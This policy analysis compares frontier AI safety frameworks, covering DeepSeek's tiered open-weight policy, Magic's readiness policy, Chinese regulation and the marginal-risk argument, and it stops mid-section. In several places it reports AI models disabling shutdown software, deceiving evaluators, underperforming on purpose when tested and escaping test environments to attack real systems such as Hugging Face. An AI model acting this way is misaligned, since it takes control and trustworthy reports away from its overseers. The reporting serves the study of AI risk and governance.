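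Judging by general ability, L3 would hardly ever have applied to DeepSeek's models so far. By the company's own estimate, V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by months, and V4.1 Flash is well behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index. General scores don't measure dangerous abilities, and V4.1 Flash could be stronger in one of the four areas. Still, most of the models DeepSeek offers would probably be L1, where the new policy adds the least. R1 might have been L2 in some areas when it came out in January 2025, because it was then among the strongest open-weight models.

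The policy is thus aimed at future models. If DeepSeek always trails by a few months, its models will rarely or never meet the L3 rule, however dangerous they become in absolute terms. The red-line analysis could identify the danger, but only if the model is at L2 or above.

The tiers, as reported, also don't account for a model's behaviour, because they depend on capability. In Fangcun's tests, V4.1 sometimes disabled the software meant to shut it down. A model that does this could still be rated L1 for loss of control if its abilities were below those of the strongest open-weight model. The ordinary safety assessment would then be the only check on it, and the reports don't describe what that assessment includes.

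One likely source of error would make DeepSeek too cautious. DeepSeek can download the strongest open-weight model and test it thoroughly, but it can use an American frontier model only as a customer, with the safeguards on. If that model refuses some of the test questions, its score will understate its ability. DeepSeek's own model will then look closer to the frontier than it is and get L3 treatment too early. DeepSeek could avoid this error by using scores from institutes that test without safeguards, where such scores exist.

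### The six-part test

| Part of the test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named severe risks | Yes | Four areas, with descriptions |
| Thresholds | Partly | Clear tiers and five red lines, but no reported scores, tests or named reference models |
| Evaluation method | Yes | Three kinds of test at stated stages, without guardrails for open weights |
| Mitigations tied to thresholds | Yes | Requirements get stricter from L1 to L3 |
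| Condition for stopping | Yes | No open weights at L3 without a sufficient margin; no release if the risk is unacceptable |
| Named decision-maker and public reporting | Partly | A committee, but no names and no promise to publish its decisions |

DeepSeek's document is better than anything from the eight other Chinese companies and goes well beyond what the Chinese commitments required. On a strict reading, it still isn't a complete safety framework because it includes no public reporting. The "partly" rating for thresholds is also debatable. DeepSeek's staff can check which tier a model is in, which meets the purpose of the test, but an outsider would have to guess which benchmarks and rival models DeepSeek used.

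DeepSeek's stopping condition applies to releasing models. The Seoul commitments include stopping development in extreme cases, but none of the accounts reports that DeepSeek would stop training a model. Release is the most important point for preventing people from misusing downloaded weights, but stopping there may be too late to prevent loss of control, since a model could cause harm inside the company that trained it.

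All of this applies to the text DeepSeek posted on 3 December. If the file is still missing, visitors to the company's website can't find any of the six parts.

### The criticisms and the case for open weights

DeepSeek published a summary, and the full policy may fill some of the gaps above. An internal document would likely name the tests and the reference models and specify how large a margin is sufficient. The Seoul text makes an exception for risky details, which might well cover a list of the exact biological questions but would not cover the name of the committee's chair.

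The internal recording of safety margins is a more serious weakness. Yicai Global describes the records as written and traceable, so an investigator or regulator could in principle reconstruct a decision later. The public would see only whether the model was released. The problem would be worse for a published L3 model, because users would have to trust that somebody had worked out the margin and that it was large enough. DeepSeek could fix much of this without revealing anything dangerous by publishing each new model's tier in each area and a short statement of why the committee approved it. Its record gives little reason to expect that. It reportedly completed an earlier evaluation of frontier risks but did not publish the results, as Chang and Hsiao recounted.

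Nobody outside the company has a guaranteed role. The committee invites experts if it sees a need, and the reports mention no audit. 刘 doubts that companies will enforce rules they wrote themselves when safety and commercial interests collide, and 观察者网 asks how DeepSeek will rate its next important model and how much of that the public will see. These doubts apply to most companies' frameworks, including many from signatories, but they matter more here because the red lines rely so much on expert judgment. A weak committee could therefore do more damage than if the lines were numbers.

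DeepSeek argues that closing models has drawbacks too. *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, an article in the Russian newspaper АиФ, quotes the company as saying that it remains committed to open weights and that the policy's task is to manage risk without treating openness itself as a risk. DeepSeek says open weights speed up research, help the economy, and allow outsiders to inspect a model and verify how it behaves. Organisations that run a model themselves can keep their data on their own machines, add defences that suit them, and avoid depending on one supplier.

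Evidence supports the point about inspection. US government testers didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to find that its models were vulnerable to jailbreaks, because they could download the weights. With a closed model, they would have had to use the company's interface or ask for access. The point about data is also strong for customers. Inc. Russia expects that if DeepSeek kept its best models closed, companies with confidential data would have to rely on its cloud service or switch to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others.

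But these are benefits of open weights in general, and most of them would remain if DeepSeek withheld a few models. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers doesn't need a model that matches the frontier in designing pathogens. The case for openness is good at L1 and reasonable at L2. At L3, supporters of openness would have to show that research and independence are worth a risk that the company can't reverse. DeepSeek accepts this in the policy, which puts the burden of proof on publication.

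That concession is new for DeepSeek. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that open source was an unshakeable principle and that even the strongest models would be open, according to АиФ, which relied on Russian retellings of his remarks. He said he couldn't see what good ByteDance had done by keeping its model closed. Five months later the company wrote that its strongest models would be open only on a condition. The document didn't announce that any particular model would be closed, so the condition has had no practical effect yet. The first time it keeps a model closed, a committee of Liang's own employees will have to tell him that the weights are staying private.

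## Has any non-signatory outside China published a framework?

Since the Seoul commitments were announced, only one developer outside China that was then a non-signatory is known to have published a safety framework. Magic, a small Californian company that builds AI for programmers, published its policy in July 2024 and signed the commitments in February 2025. The stronger non-signatories outside China, of which Thinking Machines Lab is the clearest example, don't seem to have published one.

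### The twelve companies with a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed safety frameworks in 2023 and has tracked them since. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of developers' frameworks to study how they change, also counted twelve developers. The table compares each framework's publication date with the list of Seoul signatories on that date.

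| Company | Framework published | On the Seoul list that day? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | No list yet |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | No list yet |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | No list yet; Google signed four days later |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | Yes |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | No; joined on 7 February 2025 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Yes |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, xAI | Early 2025 | Yes |
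| Nvidia | February or March 2025 | Yes |

The dates in the last two rows are inferred. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only four companies had published a framework by September 2024, and none of these five was among them. The March edition of METR (2025) already included all twelve. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, which can be true only if all five were published that year. Nvidia must have published after it signed on 7 February, because an earlier copy of METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists it as a signatory without a framework.

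Seven companies published within about three months, around the Paris summit, which governments had set as the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence of companies acting on their own, because they published before there were commitments to sign. Google is a doubtful case, since it had presumably agreed to sign by the time it published. Magic is the only company in the table that could have been on the list of signatories but wasn't.

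METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and the same number that December. Zhu also counted twelve in September 2026, although California now requires large developers to publish a framework and the European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to maintain one. DeepSeek's policy would have been the first since Magic's from a company outside the Seoul list.

### Magic's readiness policy

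Magic was not frontier-capable when it wrote its AGI Readiness Policy, so the policy had little to regulate. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Magic's research post *100M Token Context Windows* (2024), published eight weeks after the policy, describes a company with 23 employees and $515 million in funding. It specialized in models that could take in about ten million lines of code at once. Magic admitted that its prototype for editing code was "several orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models" and not yet good enough at writing code.

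The policy is accordingly a set of rules for a future in which Magic's models have improved. From the passages that METR reproduces, it works like this:

1. At the end of a training run, Magic looks at the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming problems.
2. If the model gets more than 50% right, Magic has to add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy. It must do this before it develops the model much further or deploys it publicly.
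3. If the tests aren't ready by then, Magic stops developing models until they are.
4. If the tests show that a model has passed a red line, Magic applies its safety measures. In the worst case it delays or pauses development until it has mitigated or contained the danger.

Magic's red lines concern cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication and, potentially, biological weapons. Some of the capability levels are unusually concrete. For example, a model would count as dangerous at hacking if it cut an expert attacker's cost of breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold, or if it gave a talented computer-science student with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking it. The self-replication level is a model that could fund its own operation and unlimited copies of itself through cybercrime. Magic called these levels illustrative and promised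 detailed tests before it deployed a frontier coding model.

| Part of the test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named severe risks | Yes | Four threats, each with an example of a dangerous capability |
| Thresholds | Partly | A checkable trigger for testing, but only illustrative red lines |
| Evaluation method | Partly | Magic promised tests for each threat but had yet to write them |
| Mitigations tied to thresholds | Yes | Security and deployment measures apply once tests show danger, though Magic had not yet published the full set |
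| Condition for stopping | Yes | Development stops if the tests aren't ready, and may stop if a model passes a red line |
| Named decision-maker and public reporting | Unclear | METR credits Magic with accountability measures, but that category also covers stated intentions |

The best part of Magic's policy is its condition for halting development. METR found such conditions in eight of the twelve policies, but not in those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. Magic made this promise with only 23 employees and vastly less computing power than Amazon. The promise restricted Magic little at the time, because its prototype was so far behind.

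Magic also used rivals' models as a yardstick, more than two years before DeepSeek did. Before publicly deploying a model that exceeded the current frontier in coding, it would test the model for dangerous capabilities and check that its protections were sufficient. That trigger moves whenever a competitor releases something better, a weakness DeepSeek's tiers share. The 50% trigger is fixed, so competitors can't switch it off by releasing stronger models. Its flaw is that it measures only programming. This is reasonable for a company that builds only coding tools, but a model could be weak at programming puzzles and still know a lot of biology.

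G42, the Abu Dhabi signatory, avoids the problem of a changing baseline in another way. It presumes that its own model is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be "definitively below the capability threshold". A rival's dangerous model would not qualify as a comparison, so its release could not loosen G42's rule. According to press reports of DeepSeek's policy, its reference model only has to be the strongest one available.

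Magic has apparently not published a second version of its framework, since it is not among the seven companies for which Zhu found at least two labelled versions. The tests and full list of safeguards that it promised in 2024 had therefore not appeared in a new version two years later. Magic has broken no promise if none of its models has scored above 50%. It may also have edited the framework without announcing the change, since Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same address or version label.

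### Why Magic wrote it

Magic published its policy about seven months before the UK government added the company to the list of Seoul signatories, so signing can't explain the policy. A copy of the list that AGORA collected on 22 September 2024 doesn't include Magic. The policy may instead have made Magic more willing to sign, because a company that already has a framework gives up very little by promising to publish one.

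The Seoul summit could still have prompted Magic's policy, even though Magic never signed the commitments. Magic published the policy six weeks after the summit, and it includes the thresholds and stopping condition that the signatories agreed to. Magic is therefore a less clear example of voluntary adoption than the dates alone suggest.

Magic may also have acted out of conviction. In its August 2024 post, the company wrote that sufficiently advanced AI deserves the same sensitivity as the nuclear industry, and that it wanted to push for higher regulatory standards. It was looking for a head of security to lead that effort. The post mentions Magic's commitments to safety testing only in passing and gives no reason for them.

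Magic may also have been imitating its competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by July 2024, and Magic's has much the same parts. Magic had at least one senior employee from OpenAI, Ben Chess, though he had run supercomputing there, not safety policy. Magic very likely borrowed from the existing documents, but it is much less certain that it wrote a policy because its competitors had done so, which is what peer emulation requires. It could equally have taken the format from METR, which was promoting it, and its security measures cite a report by the research organisation RAND.

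METR has since made that route easier by offering a template for developers behind the frontier. Like Magic's policy, the template has two stages. METR suggests low-cost tests that apply immediately and more thorough ones that apply once a company's models catch up. In METR's example, a developer can treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk if the model is less generally capable than the best models of early 2024 and scores well below both those models and human experts on a set of low-cost benchmarks. METR describes the template as illustrative and offers to help developers that are considering a policy.

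### Strong developers that never signed

Six other developers outside China have substantial funding or technical strength and never signed: Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI, the Allen Institute for AI, Apple and LG AI Research. None was on METR's list in December 2025, and Zhu's unchanged total suggests that none had been added by September 2026.

METR's list includes documents from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia that, according to METR, contain no capability thresholds, and Cohere's deals with risks such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. If one of the six had published even a modest framework, METR would probably have included it. Lesser documents are harder to rule out, because METR's index mentions documents of this kind, such as IBM's summary of its governance practices and Samsung's framework for on-device AI, only for signatories. A page of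 safety principles or a set of test results on one of the six developers' own websites would not appear in the list or the index.

Lacking a framework means different things for different developers in this group, because most have no model known to be near the frontier.

- **Thinking Machines Lab** has one, the open-weight Inkling 2 Small.
- **Safe Superintelligence** announced when it started in 2024 that superintelligence would be its first product, which leaves outsiders little to test in the meantime. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, is one of its founders.
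- **Reflection AI**, which former Google DeepMind researchers founded, aims to build open-weight models at the frontier. None of its models is in the rankings above, so its ambition is better documented than its position.
- **The Allen Institute for AI**, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its training data and code along with its weights so that other researchers can study them. Its models have generally trailed the best open ones.
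- **Apple** trains models mainly for its own products, and none appears in those rankings either.
- **LG AI Research** develops the Exaone models in South Korea. Its government co-hosted the Seoul summit, and two other Korean companies signed there, so distance can't be the reason it is missing from the list.

Only Thinking Machines clearly counts as frontier-capable. It resembles DeepSeek in the ways that matter most here, since it also publishes its weights and its models score about the same on the Artificial Analysis index. Inkling 2 Small is almost certainly past the early-2024 level in METR's example, so a company that followed the template would already have to apply the more thorough measures.

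Thinking Machines may never have been invited to sign. It launched in February 2025, the month the British government made its last known additions to the list. Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI already existed by then and could in principle have joined alongside Magic. Officials were collecting names before the Paris summit, and developers that started later had no similar occasion to join. Thinking Machines' safety policy is therefore a good place to look for emulation of the signatories, but nineteen months after the company's launch, Zhu's count still did not include it.

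People at these companies know about frameworks first-hand. Mira Murati of Thinking Machines and Sutskever were both at OpenAI when it published its Preparedness Framework. Thinking Machines is based in San Francisco, like OpenAI and Anthropic, and recruits from the same pool of researchers. If companies adopted frameworks mainly because their staff had seen one work or helped write one, Thinking Machines should have been among the first to adopt one.

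An American developer also appears to have no framework, which weakens the explanation that Moonshot and Tencent lack one because they work in another language, under another regulator, and with fewer former Anthropic or OpenAI employees. The American developer has none of those obstacles, though its former OpenAI staff may have brought OpenAI's testing practices with them and kept them internal.

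Magic published a framework with a staff of 23, so a small staff isn't much of an obstacle. A better explanation may be that a framework would restrict Thinking Machines more immediately. Magic promised to stop at a point its models were far from reaching, whereas Thinking Machines would be writing rules for weights it already gives away.

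## What pressures other than rivals' example act on these developers?

Like Thinking Machines, most of the Chinese non-signatories already give away the weights that a framework would restrict. Their government also has its own AI rules and its own reasons to favor open models. Both facts help explain why these developers publish so little about safety, whatever their rivals do. Foreign laws and the accidents of 2026 push them to publish more.

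### The price of a release condition

Open-weight developers attract users by publishing weights, and a promise to withhold them would affect their best models first. A company that sells access to a hosted model, by contrast, can delay a launch for a month, add filters and try again. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found that Chinese open-weight developers are trying various ways to turn downloads into income, and that it is uncertain whether these will work in the long run. Developers still looking for a way to earn money from their popularity have good reason not to endanger it.

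The Chinese government benefits from open weights too. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* describes open weights as a geopolitical position and estimates that roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, now have a Chinese base model. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, open weights also bring Chinese technical standards to developing countries. An article in Tech Policy Press concludes that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. A developer that had written a strict release condition before those releases would have set itself a stricter standard than its government applied.

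Meta does not fit this explanation well, because it was known for its open weights when it signed at Seoul and when it published a framework in February 2025. The rest of the Seoul list fits better. Eight of the twenty signatories were missing from METR's December 2025 list of companies with frameworks, and six of those eight (IBM, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) are known for open-weight models. Apart from IBM, those six are also much smaller than Google or Microsoft, so size could explain some of the pattern.

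### The invitation to Seoul

Organisers approached Chinese companies before Seoul because they thought the commitments needed support from the second-largest AI power. Singer doesn't name the companies or say what they answered. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. The organisers may not have asked DeepSeek, which was little known abroad before R1, but Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were obvious candidates.

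Beijing evidently didn't forbid companies to sign, because MiniMax and 01.AI joined Zhipu in signing within nine months. Political caution is a more plausible reason that others didn't. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically behind and reassert control when they feel strong. They felt behind after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and gave companies more freedom to catch up.

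The Chinese commitments of December 2024 contain no red lines. Singer suggests one reason is that red lines could have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show that it embraced AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. This would also explain why a company hesitated to sign a foreign text that was mostly about red lines, but not why Zhipu signed it under the same government.

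### A promise to make at home

The Chinese commitments gave companies a domestic alternative. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the effort. Singer sees them as part of a pattern in which China often launches its own project shortly before joining a foreign one. In 2023, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from the first AI summit.

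Signing at home also had a practical benefit. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance made recommendations that later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that takes part in the alliance's projects may be helping to write the next regulation, and the Seoul commitments offered Chinese companies no similar influence.

The Chinese commitments came seven months after the Seoul summit, so they can't explain why companies stayed out in May 2024, though they could explain why the big ones still hadn't joined by February 2025. But Zhipu signed both, so a company didn't have to choose. DeepSeek was absent from the second round of the Chinese commitments in 2025, which is odd for a company that supposedly preferred them to the Seoul ones. Nobody has established whether it refused or simply didn't take part.

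Observers also disagree about what the companies thought they were promising. Singer saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, thinks this consensus is largely imaginary. It points to national standards released in March 2025, which the signatories knew were coming and ten of the seventeen helped to draft. The standards also require red-teaming, but with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that developers must update every month. The questions must cover 31 listed risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

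The China Media Project is probably right about what red-teaming meant to these companies in their daily work. But the standards cover services for the Chinese public, and the commitments can still mean more than that. The project's argument also dates from 2025, before regulators began writing about models that deceive their testers.

### Wary officials and eager investors

According to Sarah Sun, whose explanation Chang and Hsiao recounted, admitting a risk puts off Chinese regulators and investors but helps American companies raise money.

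Officials talk quite openly about danger. In September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, called for vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Company leaders have become more open too. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, noted that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie had recently discussed AGI in public, emphasising safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

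General talk about AI risk therefore seems safe by now. It could still hurt a company to say that its own model is dangerous, and publishing a bad test result amounts to saying so. Even that may be getting easier, since Moonshot published hacking test scores for its latest Kimi model in October.

The fundraising argument explains less than it seems to. Thinking Machines raises money in the same market as Anthropic and has no framework. Chinese developers also need investors. In November 2026, Yicai asked in a headline whether DeepSeek had completed a funding round of about 100 billion yuan with 31 investors. DeepSeek posted its policy two weeks later. The policy may have reassured investors, but the timing is the only evidence for this, and the investors had apparently already committed their money.

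### Filing with the regulator

A Chinese developer has to satisfy the state before it offers a chatbot to the public. According to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a law firm's guide to the rules (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the provider of a generative AI product must file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial branch. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, according to CNA.

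A company's duties under China's system depend on whether it provides a service to the public in mainland China, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind that service, and some security assessments take place before launch. But no outside evaluator has a continuing role inside the company while it trains a model.

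Companies answer to the regulator rather than the public, and its rules give them little reason to examine what people abroad could do with downloaded model weights.

Filing can't be the whole explanation, since Zhipu also files its services and still promised a public framework. The rules don't prevent a company from publishing more than the regulator wants. ChinAI's summary of an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan describes Chinese regulation of frontier AI as depending mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government, with no requirement for regular red-teaming. DeepSeek's ethics committee has a minimum of seven members, which matches the size that China's 2023 rules on ethics review of science and technology prescribe.

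### CAICT's anonymous results

The state also runs tests that go beyond filing. CAICT launched a safety benchmark in April 2024, and it works with the industry alliance to get companies to take part. ChinAI's account of its 2025 tests gives these grades for 15 models, which CAICT appears to have tested mainly on coding:

| CAICT's grade | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
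| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Nine of the models were Alibaba's, four were Zhipu's and two were DeepSeek's. CAICT mostly didn't say which result belonged to which model, but only four models scored better than medium, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. DeepSeek's two models could be anywhere in the table.

CAICT named DeepSeek in a joint test with Ant Group, which found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. In another result, it identified the model only as "a domestic reasoning large model" released in 2025, whose harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it.

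Test results that name companies would put pressure on them, because customers could compare developers and one with a bad grade would want to explain itself. The industry can learn about a problem from anonymous results without anyone being embarrassed. CAICT may have chosen anonymity deliberately, since it relies on companies to volunteer their models. For the 2026 round, it invited developers to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. The certificates give companies with good models some reason to want publicity.

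CAICT's priorities may also have affected what companies test. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank, almost certainly CAICT, ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. The same institute found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

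### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The Chinese state has its own catalogue of AI risks, which is much broader than a typical company's. TC260, a national standards committee, released the third version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260 wrote it under the guidance of the CAC, with research institutes and companies.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from how people use it, and wider effects on society, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. It gives technical countermeasures for each group, then general governance measures and guidelines for developers, operators and users. One appendix explains how to grade risks, and another covers AI agents.

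Several passages would fit easily into an American company's framework. TC260 warns that models may obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their capabilities and refuse users' instructions. It cites reported cases in which models disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The preface mentions self-improving AI and the question of whether AI will develop faster than people can foresee and control.

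TC260 lists export controls by "individual countries" as a risk to AI safety because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. It names innovation as the first priority. It is even-handed about open and closed models. It worries that users can remove the safety mechanisms from open models and that nobody can update every copy, but it criticises closed models because outsiders have difficulty auditing rules that the developer designed alone.

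Companies don't have to follow any of this. Poe Zhao notes that TC260 asks developers to validate safety during training but creates no enforceable right for an outside evaluator to check. Its influence comes later, through standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, traced that route for the earlier versions:

1. TC260 published the first version in September 2024.
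2. Four months later it drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.
3. Ten days after the second version came out in September 2025, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

In May 2026 three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents, which would be the first in the world, according to Brian Tse of Concordia AI.

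These documents show developers what the state is likely to require in a year or two, which gives them a reason to start work on severe risks. Some developers may have helped shape the documents, since Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgments of the second version. But the standards so far mostly haven't covered severe risks. When China issued its first national standards on AI security in 2025, AI Safety in China found that they still concentrated on present harms, and it saw no rush to pass a general AI law.

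### Laws that require a framework

European and American laws call more directly for the kind of document that DeepSeek posted. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can add others. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and its signatories must maintain a safety framework. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

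California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a framework if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Singer and a colleague at Carnegie have described it as aligning New York with California. Illinois legislators have also taken up the subject.

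| Rule | Does it reach Chinese developers? | Does it reach small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, if they offer a systemic-risk model in the EU | Yes, if the model is in that class |
| California | Possibly the largest ones, if a model is above the computing threshold | Not with the duty to publish a framework |
| New York | Much as in California | Much as in California |

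The European law applies more widely because it covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and it can treat a public download as doing so. It exempts open-source models from some duties unless they carry systemic risk. A developer can try to avoid the law by refusing European users. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. A model can also fall below the threshold for systemic risk, as DeepSeek-V3 did by outside estimates of its training compute.

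Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would easily meet the revenue test in California's law. It is hard to tell whether they have passed the computing threshold, because Chinese developers seldom publish how much computing they use. Enforcement would be easier against ByteDance, which employs researchers in San Jose, than against a company with no American office. Thinking Machines, the only frontier-capable American developer without a framework, is within reach of the state's courts but is probably too small for the law to require it to publish one.

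There is little sign that these pressures affected Chinese non-signatories before DeepSeek's policy. The European duties for new models began in August 2025, but a year later the SemiAnalysis count still found no major Chinese developer with public tests of dangerous capabilities. Some may have complied privately, because the code has signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary. DeepSeek's policy is better evidence of an effect, since it uses the European term "systemic risk" and lists nearly the same four dangers as the code, including "harmful manipulation".

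### American calls for restraint, and the Chinese reply

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for slower frontier development. The Chinese state press took this as a bid for dominance. CNA reported that China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve the American lead and compared the proposed cooperation to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guests. Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook" for keeping China out of AI governance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "fearmongering".

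The suspicion has some basis. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China and have argued that American national security depends on keeping the lead. But President Trump also rejected the calls for a slowdown, saying they would only benefit China. Lee (2026) noticed this odd agreement in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* Each government was certain that a slowdown would benefit the other, and since they can't both be right, it seems that neither had weighed the proposal very carefully.

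The Chinese objection was to slowing down on American terms, and the state press did not argue against safety rules as such. A day after the "fearmongering" remark, Guo called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and promoted TC260's new framework, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, argues that Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, similarly writes that Beijing wants an equal seat when countries set the standards. Some Chinese experts go further and ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it has no basic federal law, as reported in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting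 U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

In this climate, a Chinese company that adopts an American rival's safety policy by name risks being accused of helping that rival. A Chinese template is safer, and DeepSeek used one, the Shanghai framework's red lines. Singer observed in 2025 that ideas in Chinese governance last longer if people can trace them to Chinese roots. The state press may therefore have more effect on where companies say their policies come from than on what the policies contain.

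Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Lee lists two results on AI: a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xi said that people must keep control of AI, but neither side agreed to slow anything down. Neither result includes a call for companies to publish a safety framework, though the talks could indirectly encourage them to. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had argued beforehand that America could neither trust China on AI nor verify what it did. Published thresholds and test results would give outsiders a little to check, though far less than inspections would.

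### The accidents of 2026

Loss of control became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. In September, TC260 published a list of reported cases that includes one closely resembling that attack. The same month, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

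Chinese officials can easily discuss American accidents, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon got out of a British test environment too. Moonshot didn't answer Reuters' questions about the incident. Two months later the company published its comparison of filtered and unfiltered models, so the incident probably contributed to its new caution about hacking.

The Hugging Face attack also gave supporters of open weights a good argument, which Chinese officials could use to defend open release. Hugging Face analysed the break-in with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 because the more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work.

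Beijing may tighten its rules on open release. The Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models. The Ministry of Commerce then issued draft export controls in October. The newsletter AI Safety in China headed its analysis of those controls "not the end of open weight".

Schaefer thinks only a major security incident would change Beijing's mind about open releases. She expects the government would then close itself off rather than share what had happened, as it did with COVID-19. If she is right, a serious accident with a Chinese model could make developers more careful but leave outsiders with even less published information.

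## Have developers without frameworks weakened the frameworks of others?

The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, now let them consider a rival's weak safeguards when deciding how much protection their own models need. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped a promise that, by its own account, had applied regardless of what its competitors did. Neither company names a non-signatory as the reason for these changes, and the rivals they have most reason to worry about are other signatories.

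### The argument from added risk

One argument for DeepSeek's relative tiers is that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download an equally good one. The same argument supports these clauses. The companies use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to what already exists.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack succeeds 2% of the time without AI, 5% with the best downloadable model, and 5.2% once a new model is also available. The new model raises the success rate by 3.2 percentage points compared with having no AI, but by only 0.2 points compared with what attackers can already do. A company that uses the second comparison could easily decide that the increase isn't worth a delay.

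But every developer can make the same calculation. If fifteen companies in turn each add 0.2 percentage points, the success rate rises from 5% to 8%, even though each release seemed to add little.

The argument also applies much better to misuse, where an attacker can choose between models, than to loss of control. One company's recklessness doesn't make another company's accident any less likely. If two companies each run an independent 1% risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

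A separate argument does apply to loss of control. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones end up with the most powerful models. Because this argument depends on careless rivals taking the lead, it is strongest when they are close behind. Anthropic relies mainly on this argument.

### OpenAI's clause

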